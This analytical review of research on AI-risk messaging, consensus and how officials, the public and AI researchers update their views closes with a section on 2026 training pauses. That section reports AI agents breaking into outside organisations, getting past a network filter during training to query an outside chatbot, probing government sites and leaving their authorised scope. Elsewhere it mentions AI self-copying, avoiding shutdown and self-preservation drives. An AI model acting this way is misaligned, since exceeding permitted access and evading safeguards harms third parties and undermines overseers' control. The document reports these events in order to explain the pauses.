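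Debates in the other states followed a similar pattern. Idaho's unanimous vote on pretrial software came after the sponsor had shifted the focus from bias to transparency. Colorado's vote on insurance followed a debate about discrimination and split along party lines. A year later, some of the Republicans who had strongly opposed the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill, which raised several concerns besides racial bias.

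In Idaho, a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit against the state over Medicaid decisions made with the help of an algorithm. This seems to have interested legislators who had earlier opposed regulating the pretrial software. The evidence was a concrete failure in their own state, and it came from outside criminal justice, where the parties already had fixed positions. A claim about expert agreement on a future catastrophe would have neither advantage.

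All four bills became law, so these cases leave out any bill that party conflict blocked. The cases are also old, and Jacobson and colleagues believe AI policy has become more partisan since 2022. They cite polling that shows growing divisions over AI governance. These divisions are compatible with Walter's results, because people can share a low opinion of AI scientists and still disagree about regulation.

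These surveys all predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack could have made AI more contentious by forcing politicians to take sides, or less contentious by giving both parties an example of the danger. Republican leaders were divided that September, when President Trump rejected AI guardrails and Senator Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI.

### When a politician takes up AI

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a politician talks about AI and jobs. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Most read a statement by a fictitious politician with no stated party, while a control group read nothing.

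The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI, while the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement said that the future was uncertain, described both possibilities, and promised to promote AI and protect workers. Of the three, it comes closest to presenting an AI risk as contested, although it doesn't mention what experts think.

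In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. So describing the effects of AI as uncertain increased demand for action, though probably by less than describing them as bad. The 2.7-point difference between the pessimistic and balanced statements is only about twice its standard error, and it could also be due to the different policy promises they contained.

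The statements had the most effect on people who started with the opposite view. The optimistic one reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, and the pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. Strong motivated reasoning would produce the reverse pattern, although people who already agreed with a statement also had less room to move towards it. Political ideology made no significant difference.

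Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI makes people less willing to act. By "politicizing" they mean only that a politician raised the issue. A politician's optimistic and balanced statements each reduced the share of participants willing to sign a petition on the subject by 3 to 4 percentage points, but the pessimistic statement had no significant effect. Each participant heard from one politician, and nobody saw two parties argue, so we can infer little from the result about how people respond to evidence once AI has become a partisan dispute.

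The effects on policy preferences may also have been brief. The researchers found no differences between the groups when they surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later. But a follow-up of that size could reliably detect only effects of about 7 points or more, and the largest original effect was slightly smaller than that, so some effect may have lasted.

### Testing contentiousness directly

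To find out whether perceived contentiousness weakens the effect of evidence about AI risk, researchers would need to ask officials, before showing them evidence, how much they think experts disagree, how much the parties disagree and how angry the public is. Party membership can't replace these questions, because officials in the same party may differ in how contentious they think AI is. Using it would also mix the effect of perceived contentiousness with the effects of other differences between the parties, such as their views on regulating business.

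Researchers could also try to change how contentious AI seems by showing officials true stories. Half the officials would read about the Colorado insurance bill, which passed on party lines, and the other half about the Idaho bill, which passed unanimously. Within each half, a random group would also read the same evidence about an AI risk, and the rest would read none. This design includes a group that Bolsen and Druckman's experiment lacked, people who hear about the dispute without the evidence. If the effect of the evidence were 0.3 standard deviations after the Idaho story and 0.1 after the Colorado story, the study would need about 3,100 officials to detect the difference.

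## Does existing concern about AI change how messages are received?

Articles and headlines about the dangers of AI usually make members of the public rate its risks higher, and in one experiment they also increased support for regulation. There is much less evidence on whether people who were already worried respond differently. None of the experiments below compared the effects of telling people that experts agree and telling them that experts disagree.

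### Three roles in one set of data

Risk perception can be the result of a message, the route by which the message changes support for a policy, or a prior condition that alters the message's effect. Suppose researchers ask officials how worried they are about AI on a scale from 0 to 100. They then give a random half of the officials a warning to read, and ask everyone about their worry again and their support for a bill requiring outside testing. These are the average answers:

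| Worry at the start | Read the warning? | Worry afterwards | Support for the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | No | 20 | 40 |
| 20 | Yes | 40 | 50 |
| 80 | No | 80 | 70 |
| 80 | Yes | 85 | 72.5 |

Worry is an outcome here because the warning raised it, by 20 points among the unworried officials and 5 points among the worried ones.

Worry also looks like a mediator. Each extra point of worry is associated with half a point more support, so a 20-point rise in worry would account for the 10-point rise in support among the unworried, and a 5-point rise would account for the 2.5-point rise among the worried. But as in the gateway belief experiments, randomising the message doesn't show that greater worry causes greater support.

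Worry at the start is a moderator, because the warning raised support by 10 points in one group and 2.5 in the other.

Among officials who read no message, support for the bill was higher in the worried group, 70 compared with 40. Like b2 in the earlier equation, this gap is only a correlation between concern and support, so a survey that contains no message can't show whether concern moderates a message's effect.

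*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports real data of this kind on subjects other than AI risk. In one experiment, 1,007 Americans either used an AI program to write a story about how cuts to science funding might affect their own lives, read a story by an expert, or used the program to write about something unrelated. Compared with reading the expert's story, writing a personal one made the issue feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations and raised support for funding by 0.16. The estimated indirect effect through closeness was 0.17. Familiarity moderated the effect on support, which was 0.32 among people who knew little about science funding and close to zero among the rest.

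The comparison with unrelated writing gave an indirect effect twice as large (0.33), but the total effect on support was only 0.10 and not significant. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show that closeness was the cause.

### Do warnings make people more worried?

The largest experiments on messages about AI risk measured risk perception as the outcome. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Depending on their group, participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

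The existential headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, where the increase of 0.31 points was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. In their second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction. In the third, people who read those headlines rated it 0.11 points higher. The 95% interval for this estimate, inferred from the p-value, is roughly −0.2 to 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in the second experiment.

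People can apparently become more concerned about extinction without becoming less concerned about bias or fraud. This doesn't address the sceptics' worry about how legislatures divide their limited time.

A longer text can change several opinions at once, though not always the expected ones. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions of it, and found little or no effect. They also gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks. Afterwards, these readers were less positive about AI's impact on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe. The evidence on whether they worried more about losing control of AI was inconclusive.

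The result on testing is less certain than the one on society. Hou and colleagues asked the same question about society before and after the reading, but they asked different questions about testing, which might account for some of the change. If the loss of confidence is real, it could be a problem for campaigners, because a legislator who reacted this way might want stronger action on AI but doubt that a testing requirement would help.

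In tests from 2023, which are now mainly of historical interest, 500 Americans and Dutch people estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century, before and after reading an article or watching a video on the subject. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Depending on the article or video, 26% to 64% of participants also moved AI up their list of possible causes of extinction or added it.

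These tests had no control group, and the second measure counted every upward move as greater awareness. If 20% of people would have moved AI up and 20% would have moved it down just because they answered twice, a video with no effect would still seem to have raised awareness in 20% of its viewers. Random changes like these would cancel out in the average probability, but the average would still be biased if viewers gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

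### Does worry lead to support for regulation?

Messages that worry people more don't necessarily win more support. In an Effective Altruism Forum post about an Oxford master's dissertation, Johanna describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans. One group was a control, and the other three each read a different article on how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

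Participants rated the level of risk on a seven-point scale. They also said whether they would support a federal agency regulating AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, whether they would support a six-month pause in some AI development, and whether they intended to read or talk about AI risks.

The fearful article raised risk ratings the most. It increased the share of people who gave existential risk the highest rating from 2% to 9%, and it had the strongest effect on support for a pause. The hopeful article produced the highest average support for a federal agency, but all three articles raised that support above the control group's, and the differences between the three were not significant. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 standard deviations or more between two articles.

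Johanna's analysis suggests why the hopeful article did so well. Readers who felt more fear were more supportive of regulation, but so were those who thought regulation would be effective and those who found the article credible. If each point of fear added 0.2 points of support and each point of confidence in regulation added 0.3, an article that raised fear by 2 points and left confidence unchanged would add 0.4 points of support, while one that raised both by 1 point would add 0.5.

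The dissertation advises caution because it tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Each approach was also tested with only one article, so some feature other than the article's emotional tone could explain the results. As with closeness in the science funding experiment, fear and credibility may not have caused the support.

In Engagious focus groups in July 2026, participants supported six policies, including incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. This suggests that such worry may not be necessary for support, perhaps because the policies also address problems people already see, such as harm to children.

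The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the attack on Hugging Face and reported a "sizable persuasive effect".

This evidence comes from practitioners and is useful for suggesting what to test. Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script, such as by acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it did not randomly assign people to the two versions. The July result is weak evidence about the effect of expert consensus, because three company heads are not a representative group of experts and conservatives may have suspected their motives.

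### Choosing the most compelling message

Campaigners often test messages by asking people which they prefer. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports one such test by the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans judged 18 messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking which of four messages was the most compelling and which the least.

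People found messages about jobs and children most compelling and those about existential risk least compelling overall. On jobs and children, they also found statements of a concrete risk more compelling than appeals to consensus. This last comparison tests consensus messages directly, but it does not show whether the messages changed people's beliefs or policy views.

A message can come last in such a test and still work. For example, if six messages would each raise support for a law by between 5 and 10 points, people might always choose the 5-point message as the least compelling. Seismic's ranking is therefore compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about existential risk make people more concerned about it.

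Each theme also had only three messages, so one message could change its score. A mental health message about AI being a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real scored low enough to pull down that theme's average. Without it, the theme scored around zero, meaning people chose its other two messages as most compelling about as often as they chose them as least compelling.

### Do worried people respond differently?

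At a Harvard event in March 2026, people new to the arguments about AI risk changed their risk estimates the most. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In both surveys, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The table covers 88 of the 89 people who completed both surveys, leaving out one who had never heard the arguments.

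| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The more and less familiar groups gave similar estimates before the event, so familiarity was not a proxy for concern. Those initial estimates did not significantly predict who would change. This fits the Bayesian account, since people who knew the arguments had already considered them, whether or not they were convinced. But with 89 people, the survey could reliably detect a correlation between initial concern and change only if it was about 0.3 or larger.

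The survey had other weaknesses. It had no control group. About half of the audience took part, and that audience had chosen to hear about a book with an alarming title. The participants' median estimate before the event was already about 50%. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only afterwards, so people who had just changed their minds may have decided that they hadn't known much before. Soares also co-wrote the book and gave the talk.

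Battiston's experiment had a control group and is better evidence that people who already expect harm respond less to a warning, because its pessimistic statement mostly affected optimists. But the experiment was about jobs, and the statement came from a politician.

Surveys more often examine whether concern about AI correlates with support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey representative of the US public. People who perceived more risk from AI were more likely to support both slowing its development and banning some systems, as were people who trusted the government. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support these measures.

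Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and also found more support for regulation among those who thought AI was risky. But support was not significantly related to trust in government or technology firms. The difference may arise because Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI requires regulation at all. Someone who trusts AI companies could say yes and still oppose a ban.

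These correlations are like the gap between 70 and 40 in the earlier example. Concern may make people want regulation, people who want regulation may emphasise the risks, or something else, such as distrust of big business, could cause both. None of these explanations is enough to predict how a worried person would react to new evidence.

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment that did test whether people's existing views changed their responses. Participants chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI, each randomly assigned to aim at either safety or innovation. They chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often. This preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally, but it did not differ by left-right ideology.

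This is compatible with Battiston's result, even though worried people responded more to a proposal's aim but less to a warning. A warning gives worried people little new information, while a choice between proposals lets them act on their concern. An official already worried about AI might therefore learn nothing from a consensus message but still prefer a bill that stresses safety.

### Less room to move

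A ceiling effect occurs when people start so near the top of a scale that they have little room to move up. In the example at the start of this section, the warning raised worry by 20 points among the unworried officials and 5 among the worried. But the unworried officials could rise by at most 80 points and the worried ones by 20, so both groups moved a quarter of the way to the top. The smaller change is therefore not evidence that the worried officials resisted the warning.

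The same thing happens with probabilities even if everyone reasons perfectly. Suppose a piece of evidence should triple the odds that an AI risk is real.

| Belief before | Belief after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.9 points |
| 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 90% | 96% | 6 points |

All four people gave the evidence the same weight, but the one who started near the middle of the scale changed their estimate the most. A sceptic who starts at 1% will change theirs very little even without resisting the evidence, so a small change at the bottom of the scale doesn't prove resistance.

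Support for AI policies is often already so high that messages have little room to raise it, though this varies by policy. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely US voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. In the poll, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, but only 59% supported national-security testing of the most capable models.

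If a message persuaded a quarter of the people who don't already agree, support for the off switch would rise by 3.5 points and support for testing by about 10. An experiment with 80% power would need about 2,700 people to detect the rise for the off switch, but only about 680 to detect the rise for testing. A researcher who asked only about the off switch might wrongly conclude that the message had failed.

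In the Harvard survey, too, agreement had little room to rise. Before the event, 73% of participants strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterward, 85% did, a gain of 12 points, or nearly half of the 27 possible.

Dividing each change by the room left on the scale only partly solves the problem, because it assumes that people move in proportion to that room. If a warning added 10 points to everyone's worry on a 100-point scale, officials who started at 80 would use half their room, while those who started at 20 would use only an eighth. The more worried officials would look four times as responsive, even though everyone moved by the same amount. Researchers should therefore report the raw change as well.

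They can also choose questions that leave more room for support to rise. In their second experiment, on protecting satellites from cyberattack, Ashkinaze and colleagues measured attitudes with sliders from 0 to 100 to reduce ceiling effects. The effect on support compared with an expert's story was 0.54 standard deviations, up from 0.16 for science funding. But the topic changed as well as the scale, so the sliders may not explain the larger effect.

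There would be better evidence of resistance if worried people lowered their estimates after reading a warning, or didn't raise them when they had room to. Lower trust in the source would be another sign. The two Harvard experts who lowered their estimates may have been responding to the moderator's arguments against the speaker's position.

### From the public to officials

The finding most likely to apply to officials is that concern and policy support can change by different amounts. The gap may be wider for officials because other pressures also affect their votes. The effect sizes are less likely to apply, because most of these experiments paid people to read a text, while officials can ignore one, and many officials have already heard the main arguments.

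Lundgren and Tallberg compared the public with an "elite" group of people who had high incomes, university-level education or similar, and managerial or professional jobs. This group had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than other people did, but a stronger preference for government authority over self-regulation. Many officials fit that description, so messages stressing safety might appeal to them less. But the comparison was exploratory, the group probably included few policymakers, and policymakers also answer to voters.

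It is also unclear how worried officials already are. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* notes that researchers have studied political elites less than the public. Ceiling effects could be as severe among officials as among the public, since almost all the state legislators in the 2021–22 survey supported careful management of AI. An experiment would have more room to find an effect if it asked about support for a specific legal requirement.

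Messages to the public could still influence officials indirectly, if worried voters contact their representatives or make AI an election issue. Trippenbach and colleagues hope to create this kind of pressure. Testing whether messages do so would require observing what voters do after reading them. Hoes and Gilardi included signing a petition among their outcomes, but the other experiments on AI messages in this section measured only what people said they believed, preferred or intended to do.

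## Do AI researchers and developers change position?

Researchers new to the arguments about AI risk have often said that a single conversation changed their beliefs, while people who had already taken sides barely changed their views after weeks of debate. None of the studies described here randomly assigned researchers or developers to hear that experts agree or disagree. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026, the order of events suggests they did so mainly because of incidents and internal tests, rather than expert opinion.

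### Judges with a stake

Unlike most officials, AI researchers can check a safety test's methods for mistakes and perhaps repeat the test, so they may give less weight to how many experts agree.

A message about expert consensus could change the opinions it reports, because AI researchers are among the experts counted. Suppose 51 of 100 researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If ten of the others raise their estimates to 10% or more after hearing that result, the count in the next survey will be 61. A briefing could then report growing agreement, although nobody had learned anything new about AI itself.

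Many researchers also have a professional or financial interest in how risky people think AI is. Strict rules could limit what they are allowed to build, while safety researchers may attract more funding if people worry. In a University College London poll of more than 4,200 AI researchers, 54% said AI has more benefits than risks and 9% said the reverse (Tech Brew, 2025). This result could reflect their interests, their knowledge, or the fact that people who dislike a technology seldom choose to work on it.

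### The least familiar were the least concerned

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 10% of the people he emailed replied. Two-thirds of respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Judging from the published percentages, only about eight were safety researchers, most of whom came through the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

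Field describes two clusters of beliefs. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The evidence for the clusters is that people's answers to questions about these beliefs correlate. But the same correlations would appear if opinion ranged smoothly from unworried to very worried, so there may not be two separate camps.

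A short consensus message would hide the overlap between some of the answers. Although 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

Many respondents did not know basic ideas from safety research. One is instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

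The difference was larger for scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors). Of those familiar with it, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Only about 20 to 25 people were familiar with it.

### Does knowledge raise concern?

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. If so, explaining the research should make sceptics more concerned.

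But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, which would produce the same correlation even if the reading changed no one's mind. The familiarity questions also used terms from a community where concern is common. A sceptical engineer might understand the problem of supervising a capable system without recognising the name "scalable oversight".

The few safety researchers could account for much of the correlation by themselves. On a five-point scale, they agreed less than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (1.57 against 3.27). If they were also two points more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, and familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, eight such people in a sample of 86 would produce a correlation of about −0.19, even if knowledge and concern were unrelated among the other respondents.

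Vael Gates, who interviewed AI researchers about risk in 2022, reports a similar pattern in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*. Researchers who had already heard of AI safety were somewhat more sympathetic to the arguments. This is also a correlation, so it can't show whether the knowledge or the sympathy came first.

Field included a small experiment in which respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned passages, then rated the statements again. Three of the passages warned about AI or other technologies, including one by Stuart Russell, an AI scientist and textbook author. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents were slightly more concerned on average after reading, but Field found no significant effect.

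He takes this as evidence that experts hold stable worldviews and may be defensive about them. The experiment was too small to establish that. Only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 for each passage, so comparing people's answers after reading two different passages could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.84 standard deviations or more. Adjusting for their earlier answers would help somewhat. A passage that takes less than five minutes to read is also a poor test of whether knowing the safety literature makes people more concerned.

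### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a much more intensive attempt to resolve the disagreement. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics read, made forecasts, and held discussions online and by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Each side looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, usually due by 2030, would change its estimate the most.

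| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's estimate went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 167 times. The debate may not have caused even this small convergence, because many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

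Both the concerned participants and the sceptics thought powerful AI was likely, putting the chance of AI outperforming people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at around 90%. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. They also differed on how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

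The two groups reached these forecasts from different starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group began from what happened to less intelligent species after humans arrived, and gave such arguments more weight.

Readers of the Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret the result. One wrote that an argument that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records probably isn't good enough. Another thought the concerned side had the harder task because it was predicting a break with historical precedent. The first reader is partly right, but a good record on questions that resolve within a few years is weaker evidence of skill at forecasting as far ahead as 2100.

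Sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their minds more than theory would. One of the best cruxes, or questions whose answers could narrow the disagreement, was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself autonomously and avoid shutdown. But participants expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

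A demonstration could greatly change a sceptic's estimate and still leave almost all of the disagreement in place. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% sees a 10% chance of such a demonstration, and would raise their estimate to 0.5% if it happened. To be consistent, they must lower their estimate to about 0.08% if it doesn't happen. The demonstration would roughly quadruple the sceptic's estimate, which would still be one-fortieth of the concerned group's 20%.

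Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This is the project's closest evidence of an effect of consensus. The forecasts don't show whether participants thought their peers would change their minds only if strong evidence appeared, or whether they expected to follow their peers for social reasons.

The project drew its participants from a limited pool. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, not AI specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism community referred the concerned experts. The result therefore applies more to committed opponents than to ordinary AI researchers, many of whom have never taken a side.

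*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same outcome from a larger forecasting tournament. Specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views.

The lack of movement may not be unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents on other topics whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated, often because both theories had become more precise without either winning.

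### Conversations with newcomers

In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, presenting arguments that advanced AI might be dangerous and discussing their objections. Most had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

Gates contacted 86 people five or six months after the interviews, and 82 replied. Of the researchers followed up, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work. Those who said during the interview that they had changed their minds were more likely to report a lasting effect, which makes it less likely that they were only being polite at the time.

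These results are compatible with the adversarial collaboration because the two projects measured different things. A researcher who had never considered the arguments could truthfully report a lasting effect after raising an estimate from 1% to 2%, or after deciding that the arguments were worse than expected. The collaborators had known the subject for longer and had to give a numerical estimate. Newcomers also changed their views the most in the Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares.

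Gates's interviews had no control group, so some researchers might have changed their beliefs over those months anyway. The evidence is also dated, because Gates carried out the interviews before the release of ChatGPT, when researchers could more easily dismiss AI risks as remote.

In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (2022), Gates and Collin Burns report that 28 researchers preferred technical texts written by people in their own field. The researchers rated essays by Jacob Steinhardt highest and Joseph Carlsmith's more philosophical report lowest. In comments, they complained about speculation and appeals to fear, and asked for empirical evidence.

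The test measured how much people liked a text, agreed with it and found it informative, but not whether it changed their beliefs. Steinhardt's essays barely discuss existential risk, so researchers could agree with them without accepting anything controversial. An author's standing in the field may have mattered more than the writing. Showing the same essay under different names would test this.

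### Do technology workers oppose regulation?

If having a stake in AI made people resist regulation, technology workers would support regulation less than the public does. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) compared 3,524 US adults with 425 students finishing an AI course in an online master's programme. Most of the students worked in computing, but only 11.8% worked directly in AI.

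The students were far more favourable to using AI, by 1.17 points on a five-point scale, and slightly more supportive of "careful management", by 0.28 points. The two groups differed by only 0.02 points on government regulation. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval of about ±0.11 points around that difference, so the study rules out any large difference.

Other differences between the students and the public might have hidden an effect of self-interest. For example, the students were more liberal, which could have raised their support for regulation enough to offset their stake in the industry. The survey also dates from spring 2021, and its questions were about regulation in general, which an engineer could support while still opposing a law that delayed their own product.

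Comparisons of academia with industry don't show a clear effect of self-interest either. In Gates's interviews, the two groups were about equally sympathetic to the arguments about risk. In the 2022 AI Impacts data, which Gates also examined, industry researchers were more worried than academics. Field's industry respondents were less worried than academics, but there were only about 14 of them and the difference could easily be due to chance.

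### Why companies paused in 2026

A company can change what it does without its staff changing their minds about the risk. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

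By late summer, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). This form of training rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

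Anthropic's models had also caused incidents. Anadolu Agency reported in *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that misconfigured tests had led the models to break into real targets. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

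OpenAI announced a wider pause in September after an incident, but news reports differ on which one. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent got past a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

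Incidents are therefore the best-supported explanation for the pauses. They came first, and the companies stopped the kinds of testing and training in which such failures had occurred. A general rise in concern about extinction would explain that choice much less well. But even someone who thinks extinction is impossible would have reason to pause a process that had just broken into another company's systems, since another breach could lead to lawsuits and lost customers.

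Internal tests explain some decisions better than incidents do. In August, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had a critical level of hacking ability, and had paused internal work on it that didn't meet stricter controls. Reuters later reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. These test results resemble the evidence from real systems that the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration said would change their views.

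There is little sign that peer opinion caused the summer pauses. The most prominent appeal to slow down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appeared on 12 September, after the pauses had begun. He argued for placing independent evaluators inside companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) that Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed and promised to match that commitment.

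Altman's promise is better evidence that one company influenced another, though more on policy than on beliefs about risk. Kestin and Soares note that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The companies' leaders were therefore already concerned about the risk.

Competition can explain why people who were already concerned waited so long to support a slowdown. Suppose a company thinks the reduction in risk from its own pause is worth less than the business it would lose by pausing alone, but more than the business it would lose if its rivals paused too. It would refuse to pause alone but might agree to pause with others, without changing its view of the danger. It would still need some way to check that its rivals had stopped, because each would gain by continuing in secret.

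Competition also limited what the companies gave up, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped developing AI. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest training run. Anthropic launched new models on 1 and 22 September.

Fear of regulation is harder to judge as a motive. The White House accord came on 29 September, too late to explain the pauses. But the Federal Trade Commission had already begun its inquiry, and executives may have hoped that visible caution would lead to lighter penalties or rules. OpenAI's call for mandatory national regulation on 9 September could reflect real concern or a preference for one federal law over many state laws.

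A company can delay its own AI launch without supporting a general slowdown. ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the company's delay while implying that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.
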